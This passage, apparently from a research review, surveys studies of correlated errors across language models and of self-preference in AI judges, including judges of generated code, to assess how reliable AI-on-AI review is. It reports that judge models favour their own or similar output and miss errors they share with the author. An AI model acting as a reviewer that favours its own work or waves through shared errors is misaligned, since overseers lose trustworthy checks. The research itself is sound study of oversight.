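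The researchers' co-failure score for a pair of programs is the difference between the observed and expected numbers of shared failures, divided by its standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / [T²(T − 1)]

Here O is the observed number of shared failures, E is the expected number, F₁ and F₂ are the two programs' failure counts, and T is the number of tests. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3 if they fail the same three tests, and about −1.3 if they share no failures.

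The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and for a typical problem 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39. The raw scores exaggerate this rise because the maximum Z is the square root of T − 1, where T is the number of tests, so it is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 21. As a share of the maximum, the score rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Both values are high, but they cover only programs that failed at least one test, so they don't measure how likely two models are to both get a problem wrong.

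The choice of model affected the score more than the language or the prompt did. Pairs of programs written by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs by different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Changing the prompt made a difference of only 0.03, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. The score also varied widely between combinations of different models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score, 0.80, while two weaker models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Using models from different vendors therefore does not by itself guarantee a low score.

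To measure how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues defined redundancy effectiveness as the gain from a majority vote divided by the gain possible if programs failed independently. In their study, single programs were fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five averaged 91%. If independent failures would have allowed 95%, the effectiveness would be 3/7, or 0.43.

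| Programs in the set have | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| the same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixed-model sets still lose more than half of the possible gain. Part of this loss would occur whether humans or AI wrote the programs, because some tests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Difficulty less easily explains the gap between 0.27 and 0.44, because both kinds of set faced the same pool of problems. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further copies of themselves.

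Greater diversity did not make up for lower quality, however. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, while the best mix of two models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. On these problems, a team that knew which model was strongest would have done slightly better by using one program from that model than by holding a vote.

The researchers left out the largest models of the time. The stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures, so two leading models may overlap less than these averages. The form of the tasks, however, probably makes the overlap look smaller than it would be in production software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that short problems with exact statements are the best case for independence, because production software adds ambiguous requirements that can mislead every author in the same way. But larger programs can also go wrong in more places,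 including the connections between components, and neither contest problems nor the missile program test those much.

### Different failures with a common cause

Test results can make programs look more diverse than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems, chosen to cover high, intermediate and low co-failure scores. In one low-scoring problem, the program had to work out how values on a grid connect. The 34 faulty programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values lay. The flaw affected different tests depending on how each program used those quantities.

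For one high-scoring problem, many programs repeated an operation step by step instead of using a direct formula, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

The kind of reviewer needed depends on whether the failures come from separate bugs or one common misconception. A second run of the same model might well avoid or notice most of the sixteen failure patterns if they came from unrelated slips. But if they come from one wrong idea about the problem, a reviewer with the same idea could accept all 34 programs.

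### From writing programs to reviewing them

These experiments compare separately written programs, and none had a model review another model's code. A model that would have made the circumcircle error in its own code might still recognise it in someone else's, especially if it checks the formula against an example. It might also approve the code because it matches the solution it would have written. The co-failure figures show which defects are most at risk of escaping review, but they don't measure how often a reviewer misses them.

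These experiments apply more directly to one method of checking, in which a second model writes its own version and a program compares the outputs. Suppose a team has one of the eighteen programs with the common fault and picks another of the 48 at random for comparison. There is a 36% chance (17 in 47) that the second program has the same fault, and the comparison is then unlikely to reveal it. Otherwise the two programs disagree on the 419 inputs, and the team can investigate if its tests include at least one of them.

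In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of separately written programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. The programs came from fourteen models and from people who had submitted solutions to a contest website before AI could have influenced them. Across three short mathematical tasks, pairing AI-written programs improved reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources. The gain varied with the task, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

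## Measurements of mistakes that different models share

The experiments on programs covered at most 23 models at a time. Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests, contain hundreds of models' answers to thousands of questions. Researchers have used these answers to count how often models from different developers make the same mistake. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so a shared mistake usually means two models picked the same wrong option.

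### How often two wrong models agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

HELM's questions have four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the random rate to 12.7%. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options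 are more tempting than others, and two unrelated people would often choose the same one.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models changes their agreement when the other characteristics stay fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, where data on architecture and size were incomplete, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

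Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered far more than the developer did. The table applies the published coefficients to pairs from different developers. It also gives a second measure from Kim and colleagues, which counts a question that only one of the two models got wrong as a disagreement.

| Accuracy of both models | Hugging Face: same wrong answer when both are wrong | Hugging Face: when at least one is wrong | HELM: when both are wrong | HELM: when at least one is wrong |
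|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 39% | 26% | 52% | 23% |
| Average | 40% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| One standard deviation above average | 45% | 26% | 74% | 32% |

Accurate pairs agree more on their errors partly because they make fewer of them by guessing. Weak models get many questions wrong by guessing, which scatters their answers across the options, while strong models fail mainly on questions where one wrong option looks right. Suppose that, for weak and strong pairs alike, two guesses match a third of the time and both models always choose a tempting wrong option. A weak pair would agree on 67% of its joint errors if half of them were guesses, and a strong pair would agree on 87% if a fifth were guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such differences between wrong answers.

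Faulty answer keys have a similar effect because they make strong models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve and make fewer real ones.

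A third possibility is that the models themselves are becoming more alike. The second Hugging Face measure stays at 26% for weak and strong pairs, which does not rule this out, because the measure would be lower for strong pairs if errors were independent. Two independent models that each miss half the questions are both wrong on a third of the questions that at least one misses, while two that each miss a fifth are both wrong on a ninth. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for accuracy.

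### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for this purpose called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A language model gives each option a probability. For one question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. This is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and c_obs is its average over all questions. Expected agreement is:

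c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

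For example, two models might each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Independent models of this accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 81.3%, of questions. If the two models get five of the same questions wrong and choose the same wrong option each time, they agree on those five and on the 85 that both got right, so c_obs is 0.90 and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.46. If they had chosen different wrong options on those five questions, CAPA would be 0.20.

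| Pair of models | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 90% accurate, independent | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Each 90% accurate, five identical errors in 100 | 90% | 81% | 0.46 |
| Each 50% accurate, with many identical errors | 64% | 33% | 0.46 |

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. The independent strong pair would therefore look more alike than the weak pair if measured by raw agreement, even though only the weak pair shares more errors than chance predicts.

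Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options, and 39 models answered each one as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models are more similar to good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on multiple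 choice.

A judge without the answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it tends to accept errors that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Another model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the 20 that the judge misses. If the two choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20, the judge credits the model with 72 correct answers instead of 60. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated less accurate models in this way, and often overrated those from their own developer the most. The bias therefore extends beyond a judge's preference for its own output, and using a different model as the judge is not enough to avoid it.

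Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. But CAPA's correction for chance agreement is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, so a tempting wrong option raises the score. Some of the trend may still arise because the questions strong models get wrong are mostly ones with such an option.

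### Measurements on newer models

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Each model answered every question many times, and Ding used its most frequent answer. To set a baseline, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions. Shuffling preserves habits such as avoiding option D, which could lead two models to choose the same wrong answer without sharing a misconception.

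| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The p-value is the chance of at least this many matches if the shuffling baseline were true. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for the two smaller Claude models but not for Opus. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. The Claude models answered each question ten times and GPT-4.1 fifty times, under settings that Ding could not fully match. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have wrong answer keys. Each pair has only 12 to 15 joint errors, so two or three such questions would noticeably weaken the result. The effect has the same direction in all three pairs, but they share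 the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not independent confirmations.

A larger comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, the correlation between errors averaged 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bugs, reducing the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would lower the share of bugs that both miss only from about 29% to 27%.

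The gap between using one model repeatedly and using different models was much larger. Chen sampled the best single model repeatedly and found an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six models of similar accuracy. A vote among three of the different models was right 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than a vote among three answers from the best one. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant on a mathematics test, where the different models' errors were more correlated.

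Different models can give mostly the same wrong answers to specialised questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on the Colombian legal system, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

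Two studies of tasks other than multiple-choice questions also found high correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés fit job descriptions. Deviations from the human scores had an average correlation of about 0.65 for pairs of models from different developers. Some of the correlation in both studies does not come from the models. An unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and an unusual human score makes every model look wrong in the same way.

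### Why vendors are less separate than their names suggest

Developers of general-purpose models draw on much of the same public material, including web pages, reference works and open-source code. They all have access to the advice to keep server times in UTC, which led to the author model's mistake in the invoice function, and to any faulty code that is common.

Some models also share a base, because many products start from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and add further training. On HELM, a Llama model that handles images and an earlier text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising if one was the starting point for the other. More surprisingly, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of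 no public connection between them. A developer's country is also an unreliable guide to which base a model uses. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Training methods may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as accuracy rises, and that this trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors distinctive. If the automated checks that several vendors use in training overlook the same kind of code defect, all of their models can still produce it after training.

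Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, creates a more direct link, because the student model can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. The student's developer can filter out code that fails tests, but mistakes that the tests do not detect remain.

According to Hsiao, American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that describe how Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones. Reuters warns that this could weaken American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, because developers there can draw on their rivals' abilities instead.

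Hsiao argues that American developers also borrow, by building on Chinese open models. Distillation is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The extent of distillation matters to a team that pairs an American author model with a Chinese reviewer, because heavy distillation from the author model's family would undo some of the separation the team wanted. But evidence of copying does not show how many mistakes the models share.

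The separate effects of these causes are also unknown. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. They suspect that similar data, architectures and training, and possibly distillation, are responsible, but call this an intuition. Lineage does not fully explain shared errors either, since Bradley found that one Llama 3 model's errors differed markedly from those of all 36 others in the sample, including its closest relatives.

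Tieman and Markou therefore tried to measure similarity from the models' outputs, which doesn't require knowing their vendors. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure two models' answers had in common. Pairs with less in common also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, a modest improvement on the 12.7 from other equally capable groups.

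### A shared wrong option and a shared silence

If two models choose different wrong options, their disagreement warns the user that something is wrong. Two reviewers that miss the same defect give no such warning, even if they miss it for different reasons. For code review, how often both models fail therefore matters much more than how often they fail in the same way.

The HELM figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. An average pair of models from different developers gave the same wrong answer to 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. They also gave the same answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong, so both must have been wrong on about 40% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't capture this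 rate because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

Multiple choice also helps models in a way that code review does not. The correct answer is always among the options, so at least one of dozens of models will probably pick it, if only by luck. Chen tested this by giving models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed the same 10 questions, according to a panel of five AI judges. In a separate test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed the same five problems, even though the average correlation between the models' errors was only 0.27. A reviewer model receives no list of possible defects to choose from, so its task is closer to the version without options.

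Unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label to a pair of sentences, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of such pairs.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a task closer to approving code, in which models accepted or rejected fixed claims. A false agreement occurred when two models accepted the same false claim. The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims. They recorded the models' yes-or-no outputs and trained probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity.

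With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell. The formula for joint misses explains why. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only families with more than one model, the first type of probe gave these results:

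| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Joint errors expected from the error rates alone | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Additional joint errors due to correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and pairing models from different families removed less than a quarter of that half. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, depending partly on the claims. Accuracy had a larger effect than family. Although the probes' errors were no less correlated than those in the models' own outputs, the probes produced fewer false agreements (9.1% against 13.3%), almost entirely because they made fewer errors.

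Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so that one might say 61 is less than 72 and the other that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, each has certainly made an error. On three of the sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, while contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check cannot detect the error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a blind spot shared by a code author and reviewer would appear.

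None of the models had written the claims they judged. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has generated.

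## Experiments on whether model judges favour their own output

A reviewer model might approve its own code more readily than somebody else's. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a judge's tendency to rate its own output above output of equal quality from elsewhere. Even without this bias, two models can miss the same defect. Most self-preference experiments show a model two answers, one of them its own, and ask which is better without saying who wrote them.

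### When a preference for one's own answers is fair

Early experiments recorded only how often judges chose their own output, which made strong models look biased even when their choices were correct. Suppose models A and B each write programs for 100 problems. Only A's program is correct for 40 of the problems, and only B's for 10. Model A then judges these 50 pairs and picks its own program in 46 of them. A perfect judge would have picked A's program 40 times, so only the six extra choices could be evidence of bias.

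Even the six wrong choices might have a cause other than self-preference. Model A failed to solve those problems, so it may not understand them well enough to judge programs that try to solve them. If it would have picked a third model's wrong program just as often, then having written the program itself made no difference.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition in models judging summaries of news articles. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, describe this link as a linear correlation, in which models that were better at telling their own summaries from others preferred their own more strongly.

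Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. As *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) summarises their work, judges favour outputs that are more familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the judge assigns to the i-th of the text's N tokens (words or parts of words), given the tokens before it. If the judge assigns every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it gave a high probability.

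A bias based on self-recognition would favour only the judge's own work and work it mistakes for its own. A bias based on familiarity would also favour code by related models and human code in a style that was common in the training data. Starting a fresh session removes neither bias, since both depend on the model's weights.

### Correcting for the quality of the answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and short Python problems from a set called MBPP+, where running the program shows whether it is correct. Eleven open models from three families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers then looked at the pairs with exactly one correct answer and calculated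 two measures:

- *Legitimate self-preference ratio:* of all the times the judge chose its own answer, the share in which that answer was correct.
- *Harmful self-preference propensity:* of all the pairs in which only the other model's answer was correct, the share in which the judge still chose its own.

In the example above, these are 40/46, or 87%, and 6/10, or 60%.

Most self-preference in the strongest judges was legitimate. On the mathematics problems, the legitimate share was 97% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for a Llama model of similar size. On MMLU and the Python problems, it was between 81% and 89%. But when only the other answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 73% of the MMLU pairs. Large models judging code did so in roughly 50% to 75% of such pairs. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they chose their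 own answer over a correct one more often. This pattern was weaker for code.

Many tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used the combined verdict of three other models as a "gold" judgment. Their DBG score is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judges prefer them:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b)] − E[σ(δ)]

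In this formula, δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, b is the judge's bias, σ converts a difference into a probability of winning, and E is the average over the questions. The gold judges preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead would suggest that Qwen is slightly biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

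Small models scored much worse. When paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for one 28 times larger. But poor judging can also produce a high score. If the gold judges prefer a weak model's answers 5% of the time and the weak model picks at random, its DBG score is 45 points even though it doesn't favour its own answers. The gold judges are also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs checked.

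Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. Its bias is

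β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs written by two other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to recognise good ones predicted low bias.

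This method depends on the two scoring models, whose scores correlated at only 0.66. The judges may have responded to real differences between answers that the scorers rated equal. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in about 80% of cases chosen to be difficult. Only three of the 100 questions required code, so the results provide little evidence about how any of these models would review code.

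### Correcting for what the judge does not know

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges prefer their own wrong answers to a special degree. For each question on which a judge's answer was wrong or inferior, they found other models' answers that were also wrong or inferior. They showed the judge each of these beside the same better answer and calculated

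excess preference = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the better one. If model A from the earlier example picks its own wrong program in six cases out of ten and a third model's wrong program in five out of ten, its excess preference is 10 points. The other 50 points have nothing to do with authorship.

The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the news-summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

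Some excess preference remained on the Python problems, mainly among larger judges.

| Judge | Problems | Preference for its own wrong program | Excess over other models' wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 107 | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56 | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83 | 37.8% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
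| Gemma-2-27B | 65 | 41.0% | 8.4 points |

The starting percentages are lower than those Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for the same problems. That team scored the verdicts by counting final choices, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probability behind each vote.

A judge might have preferred its own wrong programs only because other models' wrong programs contained more obvious errors. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise.

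The preference that this baseline removes still harms a team that relies on AI review. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs a 25.8% chance of winning, and it would have given another model's wrong programs about 15%. An impartial judge with the same knowledge would also make those 15 points of error. But all but one of the judges in the table gave the correct program the better chance of winning, even though they had failed to write a correct one themselves.

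### Whether longer reasoning reduces the bias

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. Models trained to reason at length chose their own wrong answers least often. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning after subtracting their baseline, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased when they reasoned first.

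The other two experiments also provide little evidence that reasoning removes favouritism. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same Qwen base. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, while the two reasoning versions scored 4.8 and 0.6. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised their bias slightly. Having them choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias of four highly biased models by an average of 31.5%.

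Reasoning may help a judge understand the problem, which would explain most of these results. The judge would then choose fewer wrong answers from any author, including itself, without becoming more impartial. That improvement would still be useful for code review.

### Preference for the whole model family

Giving the review to a different model from the same vendor would not help avoid self-preference if judges also favour related models. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models with similar errors, which makes this plausible, but direct measurements disagree.

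*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models of their own family, after allowing for quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of two older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Pombal and colleagues (2026) also found that judges favoured their own family when marking answers against a list of criteria.

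Other studies found less favouritism. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge preferred a smaller Gemma model 3.8 percentage points more often than judges from other families did. The same difference was 2.6 points for Llama, but the Qwen judge preferred the smaller Qwen model 2.8 points less often than other families' judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models respond safely on matters involving children, found no strong tendency among leading models to pass their own family's responses more often.

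*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers favoured their family's answers about as much as their own. But the family average included each judge's verdict on its own answer, so the result does not show a separate preference for other models in the family. Yang and colleagues also could not separate family preference from self-preference. Some judges do seem to favour their family, but the effects measured in percentage points were small and did not always go in the family's favour.

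### Judges of generated code

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues asked eight models to write Java and Python functions. Each model then judged the correctness of functions written by people and by all eight models, including itself. The judges saw one function at a time with a description of what it should do, which is closer to code review than choosing between two answers is. The researchers ran tests to establish which functions worked.

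They defined a bias coefficient for each judge and each author:

bias coefficient = (functions the judge accepts − functions that pass the tests) / functions judged

If 40 of an author's 100 functions pass the tests and the judge accepts 65, the coefficient is 0.25. A judge with a coefficient of zero can still make mistakes, for example by accepting five faulty functions and rejecting five correct ones.

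The table gives the Java coefficients for the five judges that the researchers considered most reliable. The second column gives each judge's average coefficient for the other seven models. The findings for Python were similar.

| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 |
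| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Only GPT-4-turbo showed a statistically significant preference for its own code, and the researchers classed the effect size as negligible. After its own code, it overrated GPT-3.5-turbo's the most, at 0.35, which might reflect a preference for models in its own family. The DeepSeek and CodeLlama judges each overrated their own code less than any other model's.

The coefficient doesn't fully correct for quality, because a judge can overrate only faulty functions and so has more chances to overrate an author that wrote more of them. The same problem affects the comparison with human code. Every judge underrated human code, by 0.37 on average, and Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because it looks less natural to a model. But they had excluded every problem whose human solution failed the tests, so the judges could not have overrated any human function.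 GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 means that it rejected almost half of the correct human code, which is a serious fault in a judge but doesn't by itself show a preference for AI authors.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of authorship labels separately from that of the code. They used 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one faulty, to tasks that involved writing a program, repairing one, or predicting the correct output for a test. Without changing the code, they told the judge that its own model family had generated the first answer and a different system the second. In another condition, they described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

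Two small Qwen models judged every pair in both orders. Combining the orders gives the average shift toward the labelled answer, in percentage points:

| Label on the first answer | Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your own model family" | Qwen3-4B | +0.7 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| "Your own model family" | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +0.3 | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| "Refined" | Qwen3-4B | +9.6 | +10.9 | +0.4 |
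| "Refined" | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +26.7 | +24.8 | +25.2 |

The family label had little effect, and for tests it made the judges slightly less likely to choose the labelled answer. The word "refined" had a much larger effect on most tasks. An author model's description of its change as a careful revision could therefore influence a reviewer more than knowing which model family wrote it.

The smallest shifts may be noise, because Qwen3-4B often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct answer first. The family label lowered the GPT model's accuracy by 0.1 points for writing code, 0.8 for repairs and 2.9 for tests, whereas favouritism would have raised it.

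### What causes the preference that remains

Model judges seem to favour their own output partly because its wording is familiar. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, one Llama model's DBG score, a measure of self-preference, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

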